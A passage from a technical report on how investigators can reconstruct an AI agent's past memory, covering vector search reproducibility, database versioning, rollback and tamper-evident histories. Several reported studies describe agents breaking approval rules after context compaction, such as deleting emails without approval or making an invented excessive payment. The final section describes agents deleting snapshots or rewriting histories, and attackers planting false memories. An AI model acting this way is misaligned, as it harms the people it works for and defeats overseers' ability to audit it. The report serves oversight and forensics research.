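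Two of the proposals would make the investigator's work easier. A version could identify both the agent that made a change and the person or organisation it was acting for, whereas Anthropic's versions identify only the session. A snapshot would give a consistent view of many memories at one point in time, so nobody would have to assemble it from separate versions. An optional set of rules for testing agents also requires sealed snapshots, which nobody can change afterwards. These would suit an investigator who wants to rerun the agent many times with the memory it had on 6 March.

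A product could follow part of the draft without offering any of this. The draft's simplest conformance level leaves out snapshots, and naming the person behind the agent is optional. The sequence numbers count changes to a single memory, so they don't show the order of changes across different memories. The text is also still rough, and two neighbouring sections give different lists of the standard memory types.

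## Reconstructing a past search in a vector database

An investigator can recover every memory from the time of an incident and still not know which ones the agent received. A vector database returns only a few entries for each search, and which ones it returns depends on the stored text, the embedding model, the search index and the software's settings. Some databases let an investigator search an old version directly, but most offer only backups. A log of what each search returned is more direct evidence, if the operator kept one.

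### What determines the result

To search by meaning, the software turns the query into an embedding, and the database looks for nearby embeddings among the entries that pass any filter. A separate model, called a reranker, may then reorder the candidates by comparing the query with the text of each entry. The software returns the best k results.

A common measure of closeness is cosine similarity. If E(q) is the embedding of the query and E(m) the embedding of a memory,

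score(q, m) = E(q) · E(m) / (|E(q)| |E(m)|)

The score is 1 if the two embeddings point in the same direction, and it falls as the angle between them grows.

To repeat a search exactly, an investigator needs everything that went into it:

| Part of the search | How it may have changed since | What the operator should have kept |
|---|---|---|
| Query text | The agent words its query differently in a rerun | The exact query |
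| Embedding model | The operator upgrades it, or the provider retires it | The model's version and the query's embedding |
| Stored entries | People, agents and jobs add, edit and delete them | Old entries with their embeddings |
| Index structure and settings | The database rebuilds the index, or someone tunes it | The index files and settings |
| Filters | The agent gains or loses access to some memories | The filter values |
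| Reranker | A new version orders the candidates differently | Its version and scores |
| Number of results | A developer changes the setting | The value of k |

The results can also depend on when the search is run. *Time-Decayed Vector Search in the Rhythm of TANGO* (2026) studies searches that score entries for freshness as well as similarity. To rerun one of these, an investigator would also have to measure freshness as of the time of the incident.

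### An example with two results

Suppose the agent in the invented supplier case keeps its memories in a vector database that returns the top two results. Just before paying on 6 March, it searches for "How much can I pay Supplier A?" Assume for now that no consolidation job runs on 7 March. The investigator repeats the search on 9 March.

| Memory | Last changed | Score | Result on 6 March | Result on 9 March |
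|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: Pay Supplier A in euros | 2 March | 0.82 | First | First |
| B: Supplier A's limit is 50,000 euros | 5 March | 0.79 | Second | Not returned |
| C: Ortiz approves payments to Supplier A | 4 March | 0.78 | Not returned | Not returned |
| D: Supplier A has asked for faster payment | 8 March | 0.80 | Did not exist | Second |

Memory B is still in the store with the same text and score, but D has pushed it into third place. The investigator could wrongly conclude that the agent paid without seeing a limit.

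Filtering out memories created after the payment removes D, and the search returns A and B again. This works only because nobody has edited or deleted the older memories. If the consolidation job had run on 7 March and changed 50,000 to 5,000, memory B would have a new embedding and perhaps a score of 0.77. The filtered search would then return A and C. If someone had deleted A instead, the search would return B and C, and C would wrongly appear to have reached the agent.

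In *On The Reproducibility Limitations of RAG Systems*, Wang, Tallent and colleagues (2025) measured how far new entries displace old ones in search results. They put about 7,920 documents into an index, ran 100 queries and recorded the top 50 results for each. Then they added about 1,980 documents and repeated the queries. On average, about 80 per cent of the original results were still in the top 50, and they kept their relative order. The share differed little between three types of index.

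The 80 per cent average mostly reflects how many documents were added. The original documents made up 80 per cent of the enlarged collection, so if the new ones were equally relevant, they would take about a fifth of the places in the results. A store that grew by 1 per cent between the incident and the investigation should lose far fewer results. But the average is a poor guide to a single search. With one index type, 64 to 92 per cent of the results survived, depending on the query, and in the supplier example a single new memory replaced the one that mattered.

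### After a change of embedding model

Suppose the operator switches to another embedding model on 8 March and computes new embeddings for every memory. The investigator removes D and restores the text of the other three exactly, but the new model scores them differently:

| Memory | Old model | New model | Top two on 6 March | Top two with the new model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.82 | 0.61 | Yes | No |
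| B | 0.79 | 0.66 | Yes | Yes |
| C | 0.78 | 0.70 | No | Yes |

The rerun returns C and B, but the agent received A and B. Each model has its own scoring scale, so the lower scores do not mean that the memories have become less relevant.

Results from real embedding models differ to a similar extent. Wang, Tallent and colleagues compared three models on 5,000 documents, using exact search so that the index could not affect the results. On average, each pair of models shared only 43 to 54 per cent of their top 50 results. The models came from different developers, so two versions of one model may give more similar results.

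An investigator cannot reliably repeat a past search by embedding the query with a new version of the model and comparing it with the old stored embeddings. tianpan.co's *Point-in-Time Restore for Systems That Learn* explains that embeddings from two versions of a model are not comparable, even for identical text. If both versions produce embeddings of the same length, the database reports no error and returns entries that are close to the query only by accident. An investigator who has the old embeddings therefore also needs the old model or a saved embedding of the original query.

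Storing the same embeddings with fewer digits has a much smaller effect. Wang, Tallent and colleagues found that switching from 32-bit numbers to the standard 16-bit format moved an embedding by about 0.0006. If embeddings have length 1, moving a memory's embedding by a distance d changes its score by at most d, so this switch could not close the 0.01 gap between B and C. With bfloat16, another 16-bit format, the distance was about 0.006, which is just enough for B and C to swap ranks if their scores shift by that full amount in opposite directions.

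### Why an approximate search can miss a close entry

The database can find the exact top results by comparing the query with every entry. This is practical for a few thousand entries but slow for many millions, so large databases use approximate nearest-neighbour search, which examines only some entries and occasionally misses a close one.

HNSW (Hierarchical Navigable Small World), a popular method, links each entry to a limited number of similar entries. A search starts at a fixed entry, follows links towards the query and keeps a list of the best candidates so far. It stops when the remaining candidates are no closer than those already found. If none of the links the search follows lead to memory B, the search misses it, even if its score would have ranked it second.

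The order in which entries arrive affects the links, because a new entry can link only to existing entries and may displace an older link. *A Versioned Unified Graph Index for Dynamic Timestamp-Aware Nearest Neighbor Search* (Chung and Zhao, 2026) gives a constructed example of a small graph in which each entry has room for two links. When the fourth entry arrives, the third drops its link to the second to make room. A later search may therefore take a different route through entries that have not changed.

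Deletions also affect the route a search takes through the graph. Databases commonly mark an entry as deleted but keep using its links, then remove it and repair or rebuild the graph later. The same search can therefore return different results before and after the cleanup, even if the live memories are the same.

Another method, called an inverted file (IVF), sorts the entries into clusters and searches only the clusters nearest to the query. Rebuilding the index can move the boundaries between clusters, so an entry near a boundary may fall into a cluster that the search skips.

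Search results can still be repeatable under controlled conditions. Wang, Tallent and colleagues built several types of index five times each from the same embeddings, with the random choices fixed, and got identical results every time. An investigator who rebuilds an index from recovered memories seldom has such control. The live index may have grown over months, with deletions and unrecorded random choices. The experiment did not test deletions or a changed order of insertion, so it doesn't show how much such a rebuilt index would differ from the original.

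If only the old entries and their embeddings survive, an exact search over them is a sensible substitute and shows what the agent's search should have returned. A memory that scored far above the rest probably reached the agent, but a result that depends on the difference between scores of 0.79 and 0.78 is much less certain.

### What six vector databases keep

LanceDB, which OpenClaw supports as an optional memory engine, creates a new version of a table whenever someone adds, updates or deletes rows. A program can open an old version for reading without changing the current one. Changes to the index also create versions, but LanceDB's guide does not cover whether a search of an old version always uses the old index.

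By default, LanceDB's `optimize()` command can remove these versions once they are more than seven days old. The version that was current at the time of the payment dates from 14:00 on 5 March, when the agent changed the limit, so the command could remove it after 14:00 on 12 March, less than a week after the incident. An investigator who arrives on 9 March can protect it with a tag, because the cleanup does not remove tagged versions. For developers who use the underlying file format directly, LanceDB's *lance.LanceDataset.cleanup_old_versions* removes versions after two weeks by default.

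Milvus, an open-source vector database, once had a similar feature called "Time Travel". Milvus (2021) announced it in a release candidate for version 2.0, and Milvus (2022) turned it off by default to save disk space. In version 2.3.0, Milvus deprecated it, citing its "inactivity" and the difficulties it caused for the database's architecture.

Zilliz, a company that runs Milvus as a hosted service, now offers snapshots instead. According to Zilliz's *Snapshots*, a snapshot preserves the embeddings, the log of deletions and the index files. It usually takes milliseconds to create and lasts until someone drops it. An operator can restore it only to a new collection (a separate set of entries), so an investigator's current evidence stays untouched. According to Zilliz's *Manage Snapshots (SDK)*, restoring copies the old index files instead of rebuilding the index. Of the backups compared here,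 snapshots are the best documented way to recover both the old index and the old entries.

Keeping a Zilliz snapshot can double the storage bill in extreme cases, because the service must retain files it would otherwise delete. A snapshot omits recent changes not yet written to permanent storage, unless the operator forces the database to write them first. The feature is available on request for dedicated clusters, and Zilliz's *create_snapshot()* page marks the command as a private preview.

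Pinecone, a hosted service, describes its backups as "non-queryable", so an investigator has to restore one to a new index before searching it. According to Pinecone's *Backups overview*, restoring takes about ten minutes for fewer than a million embeddings and up to five hours for 100 million. Backup schedules can be daily, weekly or monthly, and each must have an expiry period. A backup may omit entries added in the previous 15 minutes. If the agent had recorded the new limit at 10:05 and the operator had started a backup right after the payment at 10:12, the backup might not contain the limit.

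A Qdrant snapshot is a downloadable archive file. Qdrant's *Snapshots* explains that each file covers one collection on one machine, so a database spread over several machines needs several snapshots, possibly from slightly different moments. An investigator who restores a snapshot to a new collection has to set the restore priority to "snapshot". The default setting prefers existing data to the snapshot, so it leaves the new collection empty, and someone might mistake this for evidence that the memory was empty.

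Weaviate's *Backups* describes full backups and incremental ones, which store only the data that has changed. How long backups are kept depends on who runs the database. DigitalOcean keeps daily backups for seven days, according to its *How to Restore Weaviate Clusters from Backups*. Restoring a backup on DigitalOcean overwrites the database's current state, so an investigator should copy the current database first.

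PostgreSQL can search embeddings with an extension called pgvector. The embeddings are in ordinary tables, so a developer can add the "recorded from" and "recorded until" columns that temporal databases use and keep the old rows. The following query returns the top two memories as of a past time:

```sql
SELECT id, text, 1 - (embedding <=> :query_embedding) AS score
FROM memories
WHERE recorded_from <= :recorded_at
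  AND :recorded_at < recorded_until
ORDER BY embedding <=> :query_embedding
LIMIT 2;
```

In pgvector, the `<=>` operator computes cosine distance, which is 1 minus the cosine similarity. If the table has no approximate index, PostgreSQL compares the query with every eligible row and returns exact results. If the table has no columns recording when each row was current, an operator can still restore the whole database to a past moment, as long as someone set up backups and archived the database's change log beforehand.

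| Database | Search an old version in place | Restore a copy | How long history lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| LanceDB | Yes | Yes | Cleanup removes versions after 7 days by default; tagged versions stay |
| Milvus on Zilliz Cloud | None described; older Milvus releases could | Yes, to a new collection | Until someone drops the snapshot |
| Pinecone | No | Yes, to a new index | The operator chooses; scheduled backups must expire |
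| Qdrant | None described | Yes | No automatic expiry described |
| Weaviate | None described | Yes | Depends on the host; 7 days at DigitalOcean |
| PostgreSQL with pgvector | Only if the developer keeps old rows with their times | Yes | As long as the operator keeps the old rows or backups |

### A search index with its own history

Chung and Zhao's design, TiGER, keeps both current and past links in a single search graph. It records when each entry was inserted and, whenever an entry's links change, adds the new set with a timestamp. A search restricted to certain times follows only links that were valid at one of those times and returns only entries inserted then.

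Chung and Zhao tested TiGER on two standard collections, one with a million embeddings. They divided each into 2,500 or 5,000 artificial time steps and searched 3 to 50 of those steps at a time for the 100 closest entries. They compared TiGER with two ways of using HNSW: searching one large graph and discarding results from the wrong times, or building a graph for each time step and merging the results. TiGER answered up to five times as many queries per second with comparable accuracy.

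The paper does not report how much space the old links take or how long the graph takes to build, and its experiments do not include deletions. An operator therefore cannot tell from the paper whether the speed is worth the storage.

The tests also differ from the search an investigator would run. A search restricted to 50 steps finds entries that arrived during those steps. To search everything the agent had at 10:12 on 6 March, an investigator would need to include every step from the beginning up to that moment, possibly thousands of them. TiGER may lose its speed advantage with that many steps. It can keep later memories out of the results, but it would not reproduce the original search, because it would combine links that never existed at the same time and could find a memory that the original search missed.

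### Three ways to preserve the evidence

With a versioned index, an investigator can run any query against the old store, including ones the agent never tried. For example, the investigator can check what the agent could have found if it had searched for "limit" before making a payment. To show what the agent actually received, the investigator also needs the original query, model and settings.

The main drawback of keeping snapshots is the storage they need. An embedding of 1,536 numbers at 4 bytes each takes about 6 KB, so 100,000 memories need about 0.61 GB for the embeddings alone. Saving a full copy every day would take about 224 GB in a year. Databases that share unchanged data between versions need much less, unless the operator switches embedding models and has to replace every embedding.

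The second option is to keep an event log next to an ordinary vector database and rebuild the index from the log. A developer writing on ninadpathak.pages.dev recommends this after a diagnostic agent failed a test and a later turn changed the agent's memory before the developer could check it. The agent searches the fast database, and every change also goes into an unalterable log in a relational database. *Module point_in_time* on Docs.rs describes a program that rebuilds a vector index in a similar way, from a saved checkpoint and the changes made after it.

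An investigator can use the log to determine which memories the store contained at any moment. The log should include the embeddings, since otherwise the investigator has to recompute them with a model that may no longer exist. Even with the original embeddings, the rebuilt index may have different links between them, so the log is weaker evidence of what an approximate search returned than of what the store contained.

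Both options require the text and the index to match. The tianpan.co article describes an operator who restores an agent's memory to remove false entries but leaves the vector index, which is backed up on a different schedule, as it was. The false text is gone from the memory store, but its embeddings still rank highest in searches. The same could happen in OpenClaw, which keeps its search index separate from its memory files. ChronoMem is designed to update the index to match when it restores old memory.

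The third option is to record each search when it happens. For the payment, the retrieval record might be:

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Time | 6 March, 10:11 |
| Query | How much can I pay Supplier A? |
| Embedding model | Name and version |
| Filter | Supplier A |
| Results requested | 2 |
| First result | Memory A, version 1, score 0.82 |
| Second result | Memory B, version 2, score 0.79 |

A record of what a search returned, saved when the search ran, is the most direct evidence of retrieval. The investigator does not have to assume anything about the state of the index or whether the old model would behave the same way again. These records also take little storage. At 1 KB per record, 1,000 searches a day would produce about 0.37 GB a year, or about 2.6 GB if the operator also saves the embedding of each query.

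| Method | What it can establish | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Versioned index | What a given search of the old store returns | Storage for old embeddings and index files |
| Change log | Which memories the store contained at any moment | An extra write for every change, and time to rebuild the index |
| Retrieval record | Which memories a search returned at the time | A short entry for every search |

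### What a retrieval record omits

An identifier is useful only if the text it refers to is still stored. An investigator could not recover the limit of 50,000 from "Memory B, version 2" if the store had since deleted that version. The operator can either keep old versions or copy the returned text into the record. Copying takes more space and may duplicate private information.

The record also leaves out memories that did not make the top two. An investigator might want to know whether the memory about Ortiz narrowly missed or was never a candidate. With little overhead, the software could record the ten best candidates and mark the two it returned. If it uses a reranker, it should record the order before and after reranking. Otherwise the investigator cannot tell which step dropped a memory.

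Other memory, such as OpenClaw's MEMORY.md or a file the agent opens by name, may reach the agent without a search. So an empty retrieval record for the morning of 6 March would not show that the agent paid without consulting its memory.

The software may also cut or rearrange the results before the model sees them. *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) separates this "packing" from retrieval so that researchers can trace a wrong answer to the stage that caused it. A limit could rank second in the search and still not fit into the prompt. A list of matching memories would also omit the reply that Cloudflare's service writes from them. An investigator therefore also needs the saved prompt to establish what reached the model.

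An operator who keeps retrieval records and old versions of the store can check one against the other. If replaying the 6 March search returns memories A and B with the recorded scores, the investigator has good reason to trust the restored database. The investigator can then change the limit in memory B to 5,000 and see whether the search would still have returned it.

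## Experiments on consolidating and restoring memory

When a model summarises an agent's conversation, it often leaves out rules the agent was following, and the agent may then break them. Several experiments published in 2026 measured this loss. Others tested memory stores that keep old values or can return to an earlier state. Keeping old values need not harm the agent if its ordinary searches return only current ones. Rollback can repair a damaged memory, but one tested system deletes all later versions when it rolls back, so an investigator should work on a copy.

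### Rules that disappear from summaries

*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) tested whether agents still follow a rule after their software compacts the conversation. Each session began with a rule, such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company. The agent then did a series of harmless tasks before receiving a request to do what the rule forbade. A program checked the agent's last tool call for the forbidden action.

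The study used nine rules, seven models from different developers and 1,323 sessions, divided equally among seven conditions. When the full conversation was in the context window, no agent broke the rule. After one compaction, agents broke it in 30 per cent of sessions. Agents that never received the rule took the forbidden action in 47 per cent of sessions, so compaction removed roughly two-thirds of the rule's effect. Violation rates varied between models, from zero for GLM-5.1 to 59 per cent for DeepSeek-V4 and Kimi-K2.5.

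Chen tested whether the missing rule was the cause by giving GLM-5.1 a summary without it. The model broke the rule in 60 per cent of runs, but in none when Chen put the rule back into the same summary.

These sessions tested the context window, not a memory store. In one variant, the rule arrived as a memory entry, and compaction raised violations by 45 percentage points. But compaction shortens only the text in the context window and would leave the stored entry unchanged. After a real incident of this kind, an investigator could find the rule in every version of the store and wrongly conclude that the agent had ignored it. The investigator could see from the compaction summary that the rule was missing.

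Consolidation could plausibly lose rules in the same way, because it also relies on a model to shorten text and decide what to keep. In Chen's experiments, the share of summaries that kept the rule fell from 88 to 23 per cent when the word limit was cut from 300 to 15. Repeated compaction also increased violations, which reached 78 per cent after four rounds. A nightly consolidation job similarly rewrites its own earlier output.

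The percentages do not carry over to consolidation jobs in general, because Chen deliberately set a tight word limit, and a job may have different instructions or a limit on deletions, as OpenClaw's does. Compaction raised violations by 50 points for company-specific rules, which would include a supplier's payment limit, but by only 6 points for prohibitions that models tend to observe anyway, such as not revealing secrets.

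*Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) found a similar problem in an agent that was cleaning up an inbox and had to get the user's approval before deleting emails. The agent deleted emails without approval in none of 100 sessions before compaction and in 30 of 100 afterwards. The summary had dropped the approval rule in 28 of those 30. Restating the rule after compaction reduced the number to 13. A missing rule therefore explains much of the harm, but an investigator can't assume that an agent with the rule in its context would have obeyed it.

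Ordinary performance tests may not reveal such losses. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) varied when compaction began, from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens (a token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one). This made no meaningful difference to task performance for two models with context windows of a million tokens. Saving the full conversation to a file before each compaction did not consistently improve performance either. A developer who looks only at task scores would see little reason to keep the original text, even though an investigator might need it.

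### What consolidation does to provenance

Ding and colleagues reviewed 435 works on agents with persistent state and concluded that consolidating memories into summaries can drop the sources that an audit or a rollback needs. They also warn that merging can make a memory more widely available, for instance by combining one user's private fact with facts that other users may see. They inferred these risks from reading the designs and did not measure how often the problems occur.

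A count of 435 works by topic suggests why measurements are scarce. Of the works, 269 deal with retrieving memory and 200 with writing it, but only 88 with auditing it and 27 with rolling it back. *LEDGER* similarly reports finding no earlier benchmark that tests correctness, trust in sources, deletion and provenance together for multi-session agents.

A memory's link to its source may not show whether the source is still valid. *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked* (2026) tested agents that had inherited one-line memories, each linked to the record it came from. In one example, the source dated from day 31, a newer record replaced it on day 68, and the agent made its decision on day 79. Nobody had consolidated the memory again, so its text and link were the same as if the source were still valid. The agent saw the newer record only if it used one of its limited checks on that memory.

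The same could happen with the supplier's limit. If the memory contains "5,000 euros, see contract 12" and a new contract raises the limit, its version history will show no change. An investigator has to follow the link and find out which contract was in force when the agent paid.

### Keeping old values out of the agent's way

Keeping old values can make an agent perform worse if it sees them next to the current ones. *When Does Memory Help?* (2026) found that when a search returned both, agents sometimes averaged them, asked the user or chose the old one. For facts that change, such as addresses and schedules, it provisionally recommends memory that overwrites old values rather than retrieval from a store that accumulates them. Overwriting would be bad for investigators, who may need the old values.

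Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) tested a way around this conflict with *TEPA*, which moves a contradicted memory to an archive that ordinary searches skip. In the main test, a simple program had to choose the right tool for each of 160 tasks, and the memory recorded which choices succeeded. For 40 tasks, the tool that had been right before was now wrong. The researchers ran the test on 50 random series of tasks. They also asked a language model about facts that had changed, using part of MemoryAgentBench, a standard test that gives an agent information bit by bit.

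| Memory | What happens to an old value | Success after the right tool changed | Correct answers about changed facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Append-only | Stays in ordinary searches | 21.0% | 58.3% |
| Last-write-wins | A newer value replaces it | 21.0% | 89.0% |
| None | Nothing is stored | 30.9% | Not reported |
| TEPA | Moves to an archive | 95.0% | 89.0% |

Append-only memory did worse than no memory, because the program kept choosing the tool that used to work. TEPA scored 95 per cent when it stored contradicted memories but left them out of its searches. Its score fell to 21.1 per cent when the searches included them.

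Last-write-wins scored poorly in the tool test partly because of the benchmark's design. The last-write-wins memory saved only successful choices, so the old tool stayed in memory until a different one happened to work. When the new fact arrived directly, as in the last column, last-write-wins did as well as TEPA.

Zhou and colleagues also give a condition under which old memories make an agent worse than one with no memory. Let p be the probability that a search returns the old value, q the probability that the agent then follows it, and b the gain in success from the memories that are still correct. Append-only memory does worse than none if

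p × q > b

If a search returns the supplier's old limit 60 per cent of the time and the agent follows it in half of those cases, the old value causes an error in 30 per cent of searches. The memory then does net harm unless its correct entries raise the success rate by at least 30 percentage points.

TEPA's success has limits. The tool test involved no language model. TEPA also needs a reliable label for the subject of each memory, and when the researchers corrupted 20 per cent of the labels, its success rate fell from 95.0 to 77.7 per cent. On a much longer version of the changed-facts test, TEPA answered none of the questions correctly, while append-only memory answered 35 per cent correctly.

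The archive is also less useful to an investigator because, as the paper defines it, an archived memory has a creation time and a state but no field for when TEPA withdrew it. An investigator could see that a limit of 50,000 had existed, but not whether that memory was still active when the agent paid. Knowing when the fact stopped being true would not settle this either, because TEPA usually waits for several failures before it archives a memory.

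*Memory of Memory* (Qin and Lu, 2026) presents a store that records each change, when it happened, and which value replaced which. In the paper's example, a client's budget goes from 30,000 to 50,000 dollars, and the user later retracts the increase. The store follows the link from 50,000 back to the value it replaced and makes 30,000 current again. In the paper's tests, the store always recovered the earlier value after a retraction. Memory that overwrites old values never did, which was inevitable because it no longer held them.

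The store also labels whether a value was once right or was wrong from the start. This would help in the supplier case, where the limit of 50,000 was never true. But a language model chooses the label, so an investigator should check it.

When this store reinstates an old value, it reopens the period in which that value was valid. An investigator who looked only at these periods might think 30,000 had been current all along, but the separate records of each change should show the gap.

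A memory system can work well for the agent without keeping what an investigator needs. *StaleBench* (2026) compared how four memory systems deal with outdated facts. ERASE, which edits the store itself, performed best. With the model glm-4.6 making the decisions, it rewrote 56 entries and deleted 135, and an agent reading the store answered 98 per cent of questions correctly. With another model, qwen2.5:14b, ERASE also changed facts that the new information did not cover. An investigator tracing a changed fact may therefore have to look at sessions that had nothing to do with it.

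Another of the four, LangMem, either kept all the facts or rewrote them into a chronology, depending on the model. An operator who changes only the model may therefore also change how much past information is kept.

### ChronoMem's tests of rollback

ChronoMem, by Su and colleagues, saves a snapshot of the whole memory after every write and stores a short description of what changed. A user can ask in plain language to undo something, for instance "go back to before we talked about the Paris trip". The software searches the descriptions by wording and by meaning, has another model rank the best matches, and restores the top-ranked snapshot.

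The researchers tested whether an agent could behave as if later events had not happened. They gave it an entire series of conversations or updates, asked for a rollback, and then asked questions about the earlier state. They used LoCoMo, a benchmark of long conversations across many sessions, and MemoryAgentBench. The three models that answered the questions, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, are small and much weaker than those in current commercial agents.

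The table gives the range across the three models. F1 measures how much the words of an answer overlap with those of the correct answer.

| Method | LoCoMo, F1 | MemoryAgentBench, accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the memory unchanged and tell the model to ignore later events | 0.9–2.8% | 0.0–1.2% |
| Give the model the whole history and the same instruction | 13.5–20.6% | 14.9–24.7% |
| Retrieve relevant passages without restoring a version | 19.4–28.9% | 31.0–35.5% |
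| Restore a snapshot with ChronoMem | 31.3–38.5% | 44.6–55.1% |

On LoCoMo, restoring a snapshot beat retrieval by 7 to 12 points, depending on the model. The agents also wrote better summaries of the earlier state, although the gains on LoCoMo were small. The first two rows matter to an investigator who is considering questioning the current agent. At least with models of this size, telling a model to disregard everything it learned after 6 March is a poor substitute for restoring its memory from that date.

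Finding the right snapshot from a plain-language request was much harder. On LoCoMo, ChronoMem chose the right version for 20.5 per cent of requests and included it in its first five candidates for 38.9 per cent. On MemoryAgentBench, the figure for the first choice is 33.4 per cent in the paper's table but 39.4 per cent in its text, and the figure for the first five candidates is 60.2 per cent in the table but 65.2 per cent in the text. The paper does not explain these differences.

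Answers improved even though ChronoMem usually restored the wrong version. Neighbouring snapshots share most of their content, so the wrong one often still contains the information needed to answer the question. An investigator therefore cannot treat sensible answers from the agent as confirmation that the right version was restored.

The researchers deliberately made the requests difficult by leaving out dates and version numbers. An investigator usually knows when the incident happened and can select the snapshot by time, without asking a model to interpret anything.

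### Why rollback can destroy evidence

ChronoMem rolls back by making the old snapshot current and deleting every later version, which gives the agent a simple, linear history. Su and colleagues do not state what happens to the later entries in the event log. If those entries are kept, someone might be able to rebuild the deleted versions from them.

In the supplier case, ChronoMem would have three versions of the limit: 5,000 from 3 March, 50,000 from 5 March and 5,000 from 7 March. Suppose the finance manager hears about the payment on 9 March and asks the agent to undo whatever it learned from the supplier's email. If ChronoMem finds the right version, it restores the one from 3 March and deletes the other two. The agent then has the correct limit, but it has lost the 5 March version, which explains the payment.

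If an investigator rolled back to 5 March just to look at that version, ChronoMem would delete the version from 7 March and with it the evidence of what the consolidation job did. The live agent would also have a limit of 50,000 again and could make another excessive payment.

| | Rollback in ChronoMem | Read-only copy selected by time |
|---|---|---|
| Later versions | Deleted | Kept |
| The live agent's memory | Goes back to the old state | Stays as it is |
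| How to choose the version | A plain-language request or a version number | The last version at or before the incident |
| Purpose | Repairing the agent | Finding out what the memory held |

ChronoMem keeps its versions in a SQLite database and stores the time of each one, so an investigator can get the second column without any new feature:

1. Stop the agent and its scheduled jobs, so that nothing writes to the memory.
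2. Copy the entire database and the search index, and record a hash of each file.
3. In a second copy, find the last version saved at or before 10:12 on 6 March.
4. Load that snapshot into a separate agent that has no access to real payments.

The operator can roll back the live agent after the second step. In hosted services where a rollback adds a new version, the old versions survive, but the live agent would still start using the restored memory, so a separate copy is safer there too.

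### Searching a past state

An investigator can search some stores as of a past time without restoring anything, but little evidence shows how well such searches work. *A Graph-Native Bitemporal Memory Store for Conversational AI Agents* includes a small test with 60 questions from LongMemEval, a benchmark on long-term memory. For 20 of them, the researchers ran both an ordinary search of current memories and a search limited to memories that were valid at the time in question.

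Both searches found the answer 80 per cent of the time on ten questions about facts that had changed. On the ten questions about dates and the order of events, the past-time search correctly returned nothing for two, because the relevant conversation had not yet taken place. Of the other eight, it found three answers and the ordinary search found five, a difference that could easily be chance.

The researchers blame the way the search filters its results. To return ten memories, it takes the 100 closest matches from the full history and then discards those from the wrong time. Old versions can fill many of the 100 places, and the memories that remain are ranked by similarity alone. An exact search of only the memories that were current at the time would avoid the problem.

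The test also filtered only by valid time, although the store can filter by transaction time too, which an investigator would need.

A larger test of a store that records both times gives even less direct evidence. *Less Context, More Accuracy* (Wang, 2026) describes Engram, which keeps contradicted facts but marks them as no longer valid. On all 500 questions of a LongMemEval version, a model given a short selection from Engram's memory answered 83.6 per cent correctly, against 73.2 per cent when given the full history. With the selection, it scored 87.5 per cent on questions about facts that had changed and 81.1 per cent on questions about time.

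This is further evidence that a store can keep old facts without harming the agent. Engram has a filter for past times, but Wang did not test it separately, so the scores don't show how reliably it returns an earlier state. The scores also come from a single run of each system.

### Rerunning an agent on restored memory

Investigators can estimate how much one memory matters by rerunning the agent many times with and without it. A single rerun shows very little because the agent's behaviour varies at random. If the agent refuses to pay 42,000 euros in one rerun, it may still have paid on 6 March with exactly the same memory.

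Only the suspect entry should differ between the two sets of runs. In the inbox experiment, the sessions with and without the restated rule started from the same summary and the same mailbox. If the real session included a compaction, the investigator should reuse the saved summary rather than have a model write a new one. Chen found that GLM-5.1 broke company-specific rules in 7 per cent of runs when it worked from its own summary and in 53 per cent when it worked from one written by DeepSeek.

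The reruns must not cause another incident. Chen's test software read the tool calls that the agents requested but never carried them out. A payment agent could be tested the same way, using a simulated payment system that returns a realistic confirmation.

Suppose the investigator runs the supplier agent 100 times with each of three versions of the memory, and gets these invented results:

| Limit in the restored memory | Runs | Runs in which the agent pays 42,000 euros |
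|---|---|---|
| 50,000, as on 6 March | 100 | 90 |
| 5,000, the true limit | 100 | 15 |
| No limit | 100 | 88 |

The first two rows differ by 75 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval roughly 66 to 84). As a rough estimate, at least 75 of the 90 payments under the higher limit, or about five in six, depended on the false entry, because at most 15 would also have happened under the true limit. If the reruns match the conditions of 6 March, the real payment probably depended on the false entry too.

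The third row shows that the agent pays almost as often with no limit as with a limit of 50,000, so the false entry did harm by replacing the entry that would have stopped the payment, not by encouraging the agent to pay. Someone who had tested only the first two versions might have missed this, and also that the agent pays freely whenever a limit is missing.

A handful of runs is rarely enough to show whether a memory entry affected the agent's behaviour. For example, an agent might pay in four of five runs with the entry in its memory and in one of five without it, or the reverse. If the entry had no effect and the agent paid in five of the ten runs, chance would produce a split at least this uneven about 21 per cent of the time. With 16 of 20 runs against 4 of 20, the proportions are the same, but the probability falls below one in 2,500.

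If the agent refuses to pay in all 20 runs, its true payment rate could still be as high as 14 per cent at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. At that rate, an agent that handles hundreds of invoices would regularly make the mistake of paying.

Repeating the test does not correct for differences between it and the original session. The provider may have changed or retired the model, or the search may return different memories than it did on 6 March. The investigator can detect some of these differences by comparing the reruns with the original transcript. If the agent looked up the limit before it paid on 6 March but never does so in the reruns, the setup probably differs.

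### Testing investigators

All of these experiments measure how agents perform, so they leave untested how much a version history helps people investigating an incident reach the right conclusion, and how often those people misread the history.

Researchers could test whether past versions of an agent's memory help investigators by using invented incidents whose true history is known. One group of investigators would get only the current memory and the session transcripts, and another would also get every past version. Some cases should include a trap, such as a correction made after the incident or a context compaction that removed a rule still present in the store. The researchers could compare how often each group correctly identified what the agent had in its memory, how long it took, and how confident its members were in their wrong answers.

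## Tampering, expiry and deletion of memory histories

The saved history of an agent's memory is useful to an investigator only if it still exists and nobody has altered it. Agents, attackers and operators can change or delete old versions, providers delete them on a schedule, and privacy law may require an operator to erase them. A hash chain can reveal tampering if an outside party holds a copy of its latest hash, but it cannot show that a memory was true or that the history contains every change.

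### Who can alter a history

| Who | How they could affect the history | Evidence usually beyond their control |
|---|---|---|
| The agent | Deletes snapshots or rewrites a local Git history | Copies on another machine |
| An attacker | Plants false memories through a program that may write to the store | A separate log of the actions that really took place |
| The operator | Edits files, shortens retention periods or deletes a store | A copy or hash that another organisation holds |
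| The provider | Deletes expired versions, and could alter stored ones | The operator's own dated exports |

An attacker can plant a memory without breaking into the version history. *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* (Karamchandani, Nagasubramaniam and colleagues, 2026) lists three realistic ways to do so: through a compromised plugin, through a store shared by several users or agents, or with an insider's help. In each case the history records the attacker's entry as a normal change.

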